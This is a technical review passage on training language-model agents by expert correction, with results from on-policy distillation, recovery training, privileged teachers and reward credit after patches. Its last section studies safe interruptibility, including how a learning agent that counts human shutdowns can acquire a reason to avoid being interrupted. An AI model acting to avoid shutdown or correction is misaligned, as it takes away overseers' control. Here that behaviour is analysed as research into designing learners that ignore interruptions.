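| Student's | Student's | 77.3 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 63.7 |

Training on student histories with teacher actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 settings. In the other two, both on ToolQA, it scored 0.6 points below training on all-teacher data. In the three environments other than ToolQA, its average advantage over all-teacher data was about 3 points. Individual scores often have standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single difference.

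Success rates were lowest in all 12 settings when the student wrote both the history and the action, 3.6 to 14.4 points below those for student histories with teacher actions. To find out why, Gao and colleagues had the teacher continue from student histories that contained an uncorrected mistake. The teacher usually responded well to a finished mistake but often failed when it had to complete a turn the student had started. With the 8B model, its action was appropriate 80.2% of the time when it wrote both the reasoning and the command, 70.7% when it continued from the student's reasoning, and 56.2% when the student had also written half of the command. With the 14B model, the rate fell similarly, from 83.8% to 60.2%.

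These results favor leaving the student's mistakes in the rollout and having the teacher write a complete alternative, as in step-level OPD. They also weaken the objection that a weak student's rollouts cover too little of the task. The untrained students completed fewer than 10% of tasks on OfficeBench and WebShop, but their histories were still good training data. Two differences may explain why such histories worked badly for Hsieh and colleagues' 2B student. Gao and colleagues' students generated new rollouts as they improved, and their teacher was the same model with better instructions, so its actions were probably easier to learn.

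### Practice with unresolved mistakes

Gao and colleagues also looked at what the teacher was responding to in each kind of history. They had a language model check 200 training examples per environment for earlier mistakes that nobody had corrected:

| Model | History | Contains an unresolved mistake | Teacher notices it | Teacher then addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Student's | 85.0% | 77.1% | 83.0% |
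| Qwen3-8B | Teacher's | 19.1% | 90.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Student's | 82.7% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Teacher's | 14.0% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Ministral-3 | Student's | 83.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Ministral-3 | Teacher's | 15.7% | 88.1% | 82.9% |

Each percentage in the last two columns is a share of the cases counted in the column before, so multiplying the three percentages gives the share of examples in which the teacher addresses a mistake. This is 54% to 56% for student histories and 11% to 14% for teacher histories. Training on student histories therefore gives the student four to five times as much practice in correcting mistakes. But in roughly 30% of the student-history examples, the teacher overlooks a mistake or fails to address it, and the student learns to copy that response too.

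Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of recovery by having trained 14B students continue from the middle of failed attempts. They collected 100 histories containing the untrained model's mistakes in each of ToolQA, ALFWorld and WebShop, and gave the same histories to all four students. The student trained on its own histories, with actions supplied by the teacher, corrected the most mistakes and completed the most tasks.

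Students trained on teacher histories outscored the student trained only on its own text by 4 to 8 points when they began tasks from the start, but they completed about as many of these restarted tasks as it did. Their advantage on full tasks therefore came from making fewer or less serious mistakes, not from recovering better.

The students also failed in different ways. Those trained on student histories with teacher actions repeated a failed action in 7% to 9% of the test rollouts that Gao and colleagues examined, compared with 14% to 20% for all-teacher data and 20% to 22% for all-student data. (The paper's text contradicts its table by stating that all-student training led to fewer repeated failures.) Students trained on all-teacher data followed explicit rules at least as well as those trained on student histories with teacher actions, violating them in 1% to 4% of rollouts compared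 with 4% to 7%.

### Mixing the sources and changing the mix

Because the four kinds of data teach somewhat different things, Gao and colleagues also combined them. They compared three mixtures in which half of the histories and half of the current actions came from the student:

- half all-teacher data and half all-student data
- half student histories with teacher actions, and half the reverse
- a quarter of each of the four combinations

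An equal mixture of the four combinations of student or teacher histories with student or teacher actions worked best. With the 14B Qwen model, it beat student histories with teacher actions alone by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Including some all-student data helped, although training on that data alone gave the worst results. Raising the share of each combination that mixed student and teacher from 25% to 37.5% improved the success rate further in every setting, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. It was also better to include more student histories with teacher actions than teacher histories with student actions.

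Timing affected the speed of learning more clearly than the final result. Putting 80% of the all-teacher data in the first four of eight rounds left the student 8.7 to 13.2 points ahead of one trained on the constant mixture after round four, but only 0.7 to 2.0 points ahead at the end. Putting 80% of the all-student data in the last four rounds raised the final score by 2.0 to 2.9 points, or between two and six validation tasks. Doing both gave the best final score in all three environments.

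DAgger and Guided-OPD similarly rely more on the teacher at first and more on the student later. However, Gao and colleagues took each history entirely from either the teacher or the student. They didn't test rollouts in which an expert replaces individual mistakes, so their results don't show how much recovery an agent learns from such rollouts.

### Inserting mistakes into good demonstrations

Developers who have nothing but recorded demonstrations can add mistakes to them. Chen and Yuille (2026) do this in *Agentic-DPO* as part of a method that needs no live environment. The method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. At each recorded history, the student samples several actions. The program picks the most likely action that differs from the expert's and trains the student to prefer the expert's action over that one.

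Some of the training histories also contain an inserted mistake. In one example, the agent has found that a customer's user ID is 123, and the expert's next action is to retrieve her order. Before that action, the program inserts a call that looks up a product with the user ID, followed by a message that the tool returned no results. The training target is still to retrieve the order, preceded by a sentence noting that the previous call failed.

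The wrong action is always a real tool from the same task, but the student might not have chosen it. The method has already collected some of the student's likely mistakes for the preference training, but it never runs them, so their outcomes are unknown.

Chen and Yuille tested the method with and without these histories on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use problems. In the "altered" version, they changed how the problem was presented, for example by renaming tools or adding irrelevant ones:

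| Training | Qwen 2B, original | Qwen 2B, altered | Gemma 4B, original | Gemma 4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inserted mistakes | 89.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| With inserted mistakes | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |

The inserted mistakes raised scores by at least 7 points on the altered problems, but these problems don't require the agent to repair anything. The result shows that the students coped better with unfamiliar wording and tool descriptions, but it doesn't show whether they recover better from their own mistakes.

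Training on inserted errors may not teach an agent to recover from its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on reasoning that contained inserted errors followed by corrections. The models learned to correct inserted errors reliably but not their own, even though both covered the same overall range. These experiments involved written reasoning without tools, so an agent that receives an explicit error message might do better.

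Insertion may work better when it copies a mistake the student is known to make. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that kept calling the same tool after an empty result in about 5% to 7% of cases, even when it received a message that it had already made the call. The researchers inserted repeated calls and the same message into the training data. The training loss excludes the inserted calls, so the student learns to respond to the message without learning to repeat the calls.

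### Starting from real failures

Real mistakes can stay hidden much longer than an inserted error message. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 619 failed rollouts from six agents that operate desktop computers. In one, the user asks for his usual restaurant order. The agent fails to open the order history at step 3 and builds on that failure until step 43, when it wrongly reports that it has finished. Across the failures, the mistake took a median of 17 steps to become evident. The sample excludes mistakes that an agent quickly noticed and fixed, so the typical delay for all mistakes is probably shorter.

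JudgeMix's side branches stop one turn after the mistake, so they can't teach a student to trace a problem back over many turns. Hu and colleagues built training data for this as follows:

1. Collect failed rollouts and compare each with the correct values at every step, to find the mistake that caused the failure.
2. Replay the rollout to a point up to 25 steps after that mistake.
3. Have the student continue from there with a hint about what went wrong, and give more specific hints if it fails. If it never succeeds, use a teacher model instead.
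4. Keep the first continuation that completes the task.
5. Remove the hints and train the student on the continuation.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 8,600 such recoveries. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of tokens from successful rollouts of the same tasks:

| Training data | Inherited mistakes noticed | Ordinary tasks completed in at least one of three tries |
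|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful rollouts | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries from failures | 35.2% | 24.5% |

This is better evidence for recovery data than the JudgeMix comparison because the amount of training was matched. The recoveries helped even when the agent started a task from the beginning, probably because it then had to deal with its own mistakes.

The student still rarely recovered completely. When it took over immediately after a mistake, training raised the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three tries from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none, before or after training. Noticing a mistake usually wasn't enough to recover from it. Across the six original agents, runs in which the agent noticed the mistake succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. Success on ordinary tasks doesn't imply good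 recovery either. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the ordinary tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed rollouts.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined expert recoveries with reinforcement learning. A 9-billion-parameter student attempted tasks in a computer terminal, and after each failure a stronger model took over from the machine's saved state. It was told only that the attempt had failed, so it had to work out why. The student trained on the successful recoveries, then on new tasks with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, a fifth of each batch started from the state left by one of the student's own recent failures.

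The student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 25.8% after training on the expert's recoveries. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 28.0%, and reinforcement learning that also started from failed states gave 34.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't compare the expert's recoveries with ordinary demonstrations, so the improvement from 20.2% to 25.8% may have little to do with recovery. The improvement from 28.0% to 34.8% is more informative because it came from adding failed states to the same kind of training. Even then, the student recovered from at most 32% of its errors in every category except misused commands.

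An agent can also learn to recover from mistakes while learning to prevent them. In *PivotOPD* (2026), a student learns both the right action at the point of a decisive mistake and how to continue after making it. In replays of 72 such mistakes on ALFWorld, the student recovered about nine times as often as before training, and adding recovery turns raised its recovery rate by 26.9% compared with training only on prevention. Training on both gave a higher average success rate than training on either alone.

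### Letting the student recover alone

An expert may be unnecessary if the student can already repair some mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents on desktop and web tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and from 32.8% on web tasks, typically within three. A judge that replaced every error immediately would have kept all of these recoveries out of the data.

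Most of those agents used large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Students in correction experiments are usually much smaller and may recover less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later repaired only 18.74% of its mistaken steps on two sets of tool-use tasks. The tasks and the ways of counting errors differ, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of model size.

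Reinforcement learning can raise the recovery rate without an expert. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained model and its untrained version each took one action from each of the same 191 histories, all of which contained a failed tool call. The trained model corrected 41.4% of the failures and the untrained one 27.2%. This test measures only the next action after a visible error, which is easier to repair than a hidden one.

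An expert could also wait and step in only if the agent seems unlikely to recover. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, when an agent makes an error, whether it will recover. The program identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to fix, depending on the agent. A training system that relied on it would therefore delay correcting at least a quarter of those errors. They tested only the predictions, so it is unknown whether waiting produces better training data than correcting at once.

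Too much recovery data can teach an agent to make unnecessary repairs. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares robots trained on human corrections made after an error with robots trained on corrections made just before one. Even in successful attempts, the robots trained on late corrections more often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. A language-model agent could develop a similar habit, such as rereading files or repeating searches that had already worked. To detect it, a developer would have to count unnecessary repairs as well as successful ones.

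## When the expert's action is the wrong one to copy

Every form of correction described so far treats the expert's action as correct for a given history. But the student's own action may have been just as good, and the expert may be wrong or may know something the student doesn't. Copying the expert can also change behaviour that needed no correction.

### Valid actions that the recording doesn't contain

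Suppose a phone agent has to book a flight to Rome. In the recording, a person taps "Search Flights" first. The agent instead types "Rome" into the search bar, which leads to the same flights. A program that compares the two actions counts the agent's as a mistake. In UI-S1's training, the program would put the recorded tap into the history and use up the rollout's only patch.

Matching rules usually allow some leeway. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) accepts a tap anywhere inside the recorded button, but requires typed text to match and a scroll to go in the recorded direction. Zhou and colleagues score taps by their distance from the recorded point and text by its overlap with the recorded text. This leeway doesn't help when an alternative route begins with a different type of action, such as typing instead of tapping. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) gives any such action a reward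 of zero.

*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counted the valid actions on each recorded screen of 508 phone tasks in 66 apps. Language models proposed actions, human annotators added some and removed others, and a majority vote of three annotators settled the final list. The average screen had 2.95 valid actions. Im and colleagues conclude that checking an agent against a single recording has up to a 66% chance of rejecting a valid action. That figure assumes the agent chooses evenly among the valid actions. Agents and people probably both favour the most obvious one, which would make the chance lower.

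They also scored one agent, which used GPT-4.1, in four ways on tasks from AndroidWorld:

| Scoring method | Tasks counted as complete |
|---|---|
| Human judges, live runs | 32.3% |
| AndroidWorld's automatic checks, live runs | 30.6% |
| Recorded screens, any valid action accepted | 34.0% |
| Recorded screens, only the recorded action accepted | 16.2% |

Exact matching halved the agent's score. Even a fairly low rejection rate can do this, because the tasks average about nine steps. A program that rejects 8% of valid actions would fail more than half of flawless nine-step rollouts.

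Accepting any valid action corrects the average success rate but can still leave large errors on some groups of tasks. Im and colleagues report 94.7% agreement with the human judges, but this figure compares overall success rates, not verdicts on individual tasks. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, their method counted 47.9% as complete, while the judges counted 17.4%. They explain that the recorded route is often the shortest, and their program returns the agent to it after every step. This makes the tasks easier, as patching also does.

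Rejecting valid actions also distorts training. With a limit of one patch, a student that never makes a real mistake but leaves the recorded route on one turn in five would reach the last step of a ten-step task in only 44% of rollouts. Reinforcement learning penalises valid actions as well. If the student samples eight actions at one screen, of which four match the recording, two are valid alternatives and two are wrong, GRPO rewards the four matches and penalises the valid alternatives as much as the wrong actions.

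*GUI-Libra* calls such rewards partially verifiable: a match shows that an action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is invalid. It gives a lower bound on an agent's chance $J$ of completing a live task of $T$ steps:

$$J \ge 1 - T\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

$M$ is the average probability that the agent gives to the recorded action on recorded screens, and $\eta$ is the probability it gives to other valid actions. $C$ measures how much more often the agent reaches some situation than the recordings do. With $T=10$, $C=1$, $M=0.75$ and $\eta=0.2$, the agent completes at least half of its tasks. If training moves all of that 0.2 onto the recorded actions, $M$ rises to 0.95, but this lower bound stays at one half.

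*GUI-Libra* shrinks the penalty for mismatches by an amount that depends on how the other actions sampled at that screen fared. It also adds a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the model it started from. The full recipe raised AndroidWorld scores by 15.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 12.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. However, the recipe also includes new reasoning data and a different kind of fine-tuning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the smaller penalty.

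A more direct remedy is to collect more answers. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several recordings of the same task into a graph and accepts any route through it that reaches the end. *LiteGUI* (2026) uses human-verified sets of valid actions and, during distillation, shows the teacher the one closest to the student's proposal. In the flight example, the teacher would help the student type "Rome" instead of steering it towards the button.

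Live tests can also reject valid solutions. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed desktop runs that automatic tests had marked as failures and agreed that 34 had succeeded. Some tests assumed a single solution, and one rejected a run because the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface.

### Experts that make mistakes

DAgger cannot detect an expert's mistakes. Its guarantee is relative to the expert, so a student can satisfy it while repeating all of the expert's errors.

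Lyu and colleagues argue that DAgger relies too heavily on the teacher. They say it suits tasks such as robot control, where an expert can judge each situation as it arises and give reliable labels, but that neither condition holds for agents that use tools. Their method, SCoRe, therefore keeps a correction only if the student then reaches the right answer. They expect a weaker teacher to reduce the amount of training data but have little effect on its quality.

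This filter evaluates the whole attempt, so it can keep a bad correction that the student recovers from, or discard a good one when the student fails for another reason.

Hsieh and colleagues roughly measured how much an expert's failures hurt the student trained on them. When they left the expert's failed AppWorld rollouts, about 10% of the total, in the demonstrations, scores on familiar apps barely changed. On new apps, the 9B student's score fell from 65.0 to 60.7, a drop of about 18 tasks, and the 2B student's fell from 19.2 to 17.8. The drop might be larger on AutomationBench, where the expert failed far more often, but they didn't make this comparison there.

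A model may also be better at judging actions than at choosing them. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They started with a 770-million-parameter agent trained on demonstrations and used GPT-4 in two ways. In one, the agent acted for several steps, GPT-4 proposed the next action, and the agent learned to copy it. In the other, GPT-4 read stretches of 20 steps and listed the steps that had helped with the task. They trained a small feedback model on these judgments, then trained the agent on its own actions that the feedback model approved. In both cases, GPT-4 could write up to 100,000 tokens per benchmark.

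The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in new environments. Touchdown is a set of navigation tasks that use street photographs.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Copying GPT-4's proposed actions | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Training on approved actions | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |

Copying GPT-4's actions made the agent worse on two of the three benchmarks, while training on approved actions helped slightly on all three. When the feedback model also evaluated the agent's actions in the new environments, another round of training raised the scores to 74.6, 49.3 and 62.8 without using GPT-4 again.

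GPT-4 almost never completed a task alone, so it was a poor expert to copy. Zhong, Misra and colleagues add that having many possible actions, as in ScienceWorld, makes it harder to choose a good action but no harder to judge one. The equal budget also favoured feedback, because GPT-4 could judge 20 steps in a single response. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better judgement.

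*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 65.7% of ALFWorld's tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and that a small model trained with the paper's method learned well from GPT-4o's corrections. The result is mainly of historical interest, because later models are much better at these tasks.

Feedback can also be wrong. Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own proposed actions on phone tasks before executing them. Only 53% of the actions it flagged were wrong. The review corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 correct ones with wrong ones, and the success rate fell from 42.7% to 38.2%.

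### Actions whose reasons the student can't see

An action can be right for the expert but bad for the student to copy. Suppose an agent has to send a report to the user's manager, who is one of four colleagues. The expert already knows the manager's name and sends the report immediately. The student doesn't know it but could look it up in the staff directory.

If each colleague is the manager in a quarter of the training tasks, the student that best fits the expert's actions gives each name a probability of 25%, so it sends the report to the wrong person three times out of four. It never learns to open the directory because the expert never does, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help.

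Choudhury and Sodhi turn this kind of extra knowledge into a teaching tool. In their method, LEAP, the teacher has privileged information, which is available during training but hidden from the student. In ALFWorld's household tasks it includes the locations of objects, and in WebShop it includes the features and price of the right product. In InterCode Bash, a set of command-line tasks, it is the correct command. The method works as follows:

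1. Train the student on demonstrations.
2. Have the student attempt tasks alone.
3. Show the teacher each failed attempt along with the privileged information. The teacher picks the steps that need correcting and rewrites their reasoning and actions.
4. Add these corrections to the existing data, train the student on all of it, and repeat.

The corrections are never executed, so the student's mistakes stay in its history, as in step-level OPD. The teacher is instructed to use the privileged information without revealing it. In one example, the student is looking for two mobile phones and opens drawers one after another. The teacher knows that a phone is on the desk, but writes in its correction only that people often leave phones on desks, so looking there would be more efficient.

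Choudhury and Sodhi tested how much a teacher should use its privileged information when correcting a student. They wrote five sets of instructions for the teacher, ranging from using none of this information to using it freely, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the corrections produced under each. The student completed 65.7% of ALFWorld's tasks before any corrections. After one round of training, it completed 73.1% with the teacher that used no privileged information and 91.0% with the middle teacher, but only 5.2% with the teacher that used the information freely.

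The corrections for a task that involved finding two kettles show why. The least informed teacher suggested cabinets and countertops, which was sensible but wrong. The most informed one told the student to go straight to stove burner 4 because the kettle was there, which the student had no way of knowing. The middle teacher chose the same burner but explained that kettles are often on burners or countertops. That explanation still doesn't justify choosing burner 4 over the others, so some guessing remains in the training data.

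Their theory expresses the same trade-off. Let $J$ be the expected total reward over $T$ turns. After enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\epsilon + \gamma).$$

$\pi^E$ is the privileged teacher, and $H$ is the largest drop in reward that a single departure from its actions can cause. $\gamma$ is the learner's average regret, which shrinks with more rounds. $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best student that sees only the history. More privileged information raises the teacher's reward but also raises $\epsilon$.

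In the manager example, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. It is 1.5 on average for a student that guesses among the four names, and 2, the largest possible value, for a student that opens the directory. By this measure, the student that always succeeds is a worse copy of the expert than the one that usually fails.

Choudhury and Sodhi's solution is a constrained expert. It stays as close as possible to the privileged teacher while remaining within a set distance of what the same teacher would do with only the student's history. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

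$$\pi^E(a\mid s)\;\pi^E(a\mid h)^{\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the privileged information, $h$ is the history, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the history more weight. Suppose the informed teacher sends the report to the manager 96% of the time and opens the directory 1% of the time, while the uninformed teacher opens the directory 96% of the time and picks each name 1% of the time. The constrained expert then opens the directory 1% of the time with $\lambda=0$, 49% with $\lambda=1$ and 99% with $\lambda=2$. GPT-4o's probabilities weren't available, so Choudhury and Sodhi approximated this expert through their instructions. Their experiments support the general trade-off but don't test the formula.

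The table shows LEAP's best results with GPT-4o as the teacher. The WebShop figures are scores, and the others are success rates.

| Benchmark and student | After demonstrations | After LEAP | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms, 8B | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop, 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash, 8B | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| InterCode Bash, 70B | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

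The students that beat GPT-4o were compared with a version that lacked the privileged information it had used for teaching. On ALFWorld, this information seems to have mattered more than the teacher's strength, since the 8B model also reached 91.8% when its teacher was a copy of itself with privileged information. On WebShop, the same approach reached only 39.8.

The student also needed corrections to its own mistakes. A student trained only on demonstrations by a privileged teacher completed 42.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, even though the teacher concealed its privileged information. The teacher always had the right location, so its demonstrations never showed what to do after looking in the wrong place. The student's successful attempts were short, averaging 8.4 actions, but it often repeated locations or hallucinated objects when its first guess was wrong.

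More recent work finds similar problems in mathematics. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. They warn that the learning model can memorise shortcuts that won't be available in use, and cite losses of up to 17% in models that reason before answering. They caution that small mathematics benchmarks are noisy, and recommend repeating such experiments with the solution replaced by empty or random information.

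The teacher of Gao and colleagues also had extra guidance, but its actions were still good training targets because a student can learn a general strategy, unlike the location of a particular kettle. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) constrains the informed teacher through training rather than through its instructions, rewarding it both for completing tasks and for staying close to what the uninformed student would do.

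An expert may also rely on ability that the student lacks, as in Ross and Bagnell's example of the short road between the cliffs. In SCoRe, Lyu and colleagues set aside tasks that the student couldn't complete even after five corrections. After training on corrected attempts at other tasks, the student solved 17.3% of a held-out set of these hard tasks in mathematics and 20.4% in search. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to 24.3% and 26.3%. Some of the corrections had therefore come too early in the student's training.

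### Overwriting actions that were already right

DAgger trains the student on the expert's action at every turn, even when the student's own action would have worked. If the student would search the calendar code for "February" and the expert would search for "leap", both choices are reasonable, but training still pushes the student towards the expert's. This moves the student further from its original behaviour, and training on another model's text can make it lose other abilities. The student may also pick up a style of reasoning that doesn't suit it, as may have happened when another model wrote the reasoning for UI-S1's patches.

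Hsieh and colleagues tested a way to limit such changes in JudgeMix. The loss at turn $t$ is

$$-\omega_t\,\log\hat\pi(a_t^*\mid h_t),$$

where $a_t^*$ is the expert's action. The weight $\omega_t$ is 1 if the judge rejected the student's proposal and $w$ if the judge accepted it. With $w=1$, the student copies the expert equally at every turn. With $w=0$, it trains only on turns that it got wrong.

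They varied $w$ on AppWorld. The 9B student improved steadily as $w$ fell and did best at $w=0$, with no training at all on turns it already got right. The 2B student did best at $w=0.5$. The table compares equal weights with JudgeMix's main results, which use the lower weights:

| Student and test | Equal weights | Lower weight on accepted turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, familiar apps | 38.3 | 40.9 |
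| 2B, new apps | 21.9 | 23.3 |
| 9B, familiar apps | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| 9B, new apps | 66.2 | 69.8 |

The largest gain was 3.6 points, or about 15 tasks, by the 9B student on new apps. The same student gained only about two tasks on familiar apps. On AutomationBench, the main results are identical to those with equal weights, so the lower weight contributed nothing to JudgeMix's lead there.

Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that a weak student may reach a correct action through poor reasoning, so copying some of the expert's reasoning still helps, while a stronger student's reasoning is more reliable and doesn't need to be changed. They didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. The untrained 2B student almost never completed a task, so it may have needed more examples of any kind. The judge may also have accepted more of this student's mistakes, in which case $w=0$ would have removed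 training where the student needed it.

LEAP's results are a reason not to make training gentler everywhere. Its teacher already picks out the steps that need correcting, and on those steps direct copying worked best. After one round, a student that copied the corrections completed 91.0% of ALFWorld's tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 71.6% for a student trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also keeps the student close to its previous version.

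To test the conjecture, a developer could have the judge rate the student's reasoning separately from its action, and lower the weight only where both were sound. If $w=0$ is too low for the 2B student because its reasoning is poor, this should help it more than a weight of 0.5 on every accepted turn. A second run that dropped the same number of turns at random would show how much losing examples matters.

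## Credit for corrected steps and reliance on correction

Correction can mislead the student even when the expert's action is worth copying. After a patch, the student sees the screen that the right action would have opened, so a student that learns from what follows its actions could learn that its mistake was harmless. It would then rely on correction, meaning that it would do worse alone than a comparable student trained without the help.

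### Who earns the reward that follows a patch

The risk is clearest in reinforcement learning, where later rewards count towards earlier actions. Lu and colleagues give each step of a UI-S1 rollout the reward

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}}.$$

Each part is scored 1 or 0 and counts only if all the parts before it are 1. A well-formed response with the wrong type of action earns 0.1, a tap in the wrong place earns 0.5, and a response that matches the recording earns 1.

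An action's return is its own reward plus the later ones, which shrink by a discount of 0.5 per step. Suppose a recording has four steps, and the student chooses the wrong type of action on the third. The program patches it, and the student gets the fourth step right:

| Step | Reward | Return if all later rewards count | Return if counting stops at the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.525 |
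| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right action on step 3 would have returned 1.5. If all later rewards count, the mistake lowers the return by 0.9, which is only the reward lost on that step, because the patch makes step 4 available either way. If counting stops, the mistake lowers the return by 1.4. Both rules penalize the mistake, but the first understates the damage. Under that rule, a patch would remove the penalty completely in a task that rewards only final success, since the right and wrong actions would lead to the same reward.

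UI-S1 stops counting. The return for step $t$ runs up to

$$t_{\text{end}}=\min\big(\max\{k\ge t:\ \text{steps } t \text{ to } k \text{ all match}\}+1,\ T\big),$$

where $T$ is the last step of the rollout. For steps 1 and 2 in the example, $t_{\text{end}}$ is 3, so they share the cost of the mistake but get no credit for what follows the patch. For step 3 itself, no $k$ meets the condition, and the formula has no value. The natural reading is that counting stops at step 3, which gives 0.1. A program that used $k=t$ as a default would include step 4 and give 0.6, the credit that the rule exists to exclude.

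The paper also doesn't specify which text the training uses at a patched step. Its pseudocode stores the recorded action in the trajectory and drops the student's proposal, but the return formula depends on the proposal. Training on the proposal would discourage the mistake, while training on the recorded action would make the student practise an action it didn't choose and leave the mistake unpenalised. Lu and colleagues have released their code, which would show which text is used.

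The wrong action may also receive some credit in another way. The program compares a step's return with those of other rollouts at the same step, also compares whole rollouts, and adds the two results. The paper describes the second comparison as using the total return, but its formula uses the return at the last step, which is only that step's reward. Under the formula as written, a corrected rollout that ends well scores as high as a flawless one, and every step in it receives the bonus.

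Suppose two of four rollouts are flawless, one is wrong only on step 3, and one is wrong on steps 3 and 4. In the third rollout, the wrong proposal gets +0.58 from the comparison of whole rollouts and −1 from the comparison at step 3, for a total of −0.42. If all later rewards counted, the comparison at step 3 would give −0.58 and the total would be zero, so training wouldn't discourage the mistake.

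In practice, the cut-off rule made little difference. With one patch, the AndroidWorld score was 28.0 with the rule and 27.9 without it. With two patches, the scores were 28.9 and 27.7, and with no cap on patches, they were 28.4 and 27.4. The score was higher with the rule each time, but the largest gap, 1.2 points, amounts to between one and two tasks.

A developer could also prevent unearned credit by setting the discount to zero, so that later rewards are ignored, but students trained this way did worse. In nine pairs of runs without patches, they got through 22% of the average recorded task, compared with about 27% for students trained with a discount of 0.5.

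### Learners that ignore interruptions and learners that adapt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) raised the same problem earlier, for agents that people interrupt. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It often rains, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. A robot that counts the shutdowns as part of its task has a reason to stay inside. The paper calls a learner safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

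Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the long-term reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, they adjust the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \quad\text{(Q-learning)},\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}) \quad\text{(Sarsa)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that runs next. If a person overrides that next action, the override enters Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes so if it draws the next action in its update from its own policy, whatever actually ran.

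In a counterexample for Sarsa with a discount of 0.5, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per turn or move to a state where the reward is 1 per turn. In that second state, a person may force it to take an action that earns no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so a learner that accounts for the interruptions stays put.

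The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions therefore have to fail sometimes, although their probability of success can rise towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, are as easy to make safely interruptible. GRPO and similar methods for language models are policy-search methods.

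Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any rule that replaces an agent's chosen action with another, which includes expert correction:

| Learner | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, with the next action drawn from its own policy | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, with the next action that actually ran | Allows for later modifications, but not for one on the current turn |
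| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Allow for all of them |

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa again assume endless exploration of a small set of states. Sarsa with executed actions also requires a stable solution, which doesn't always exist.

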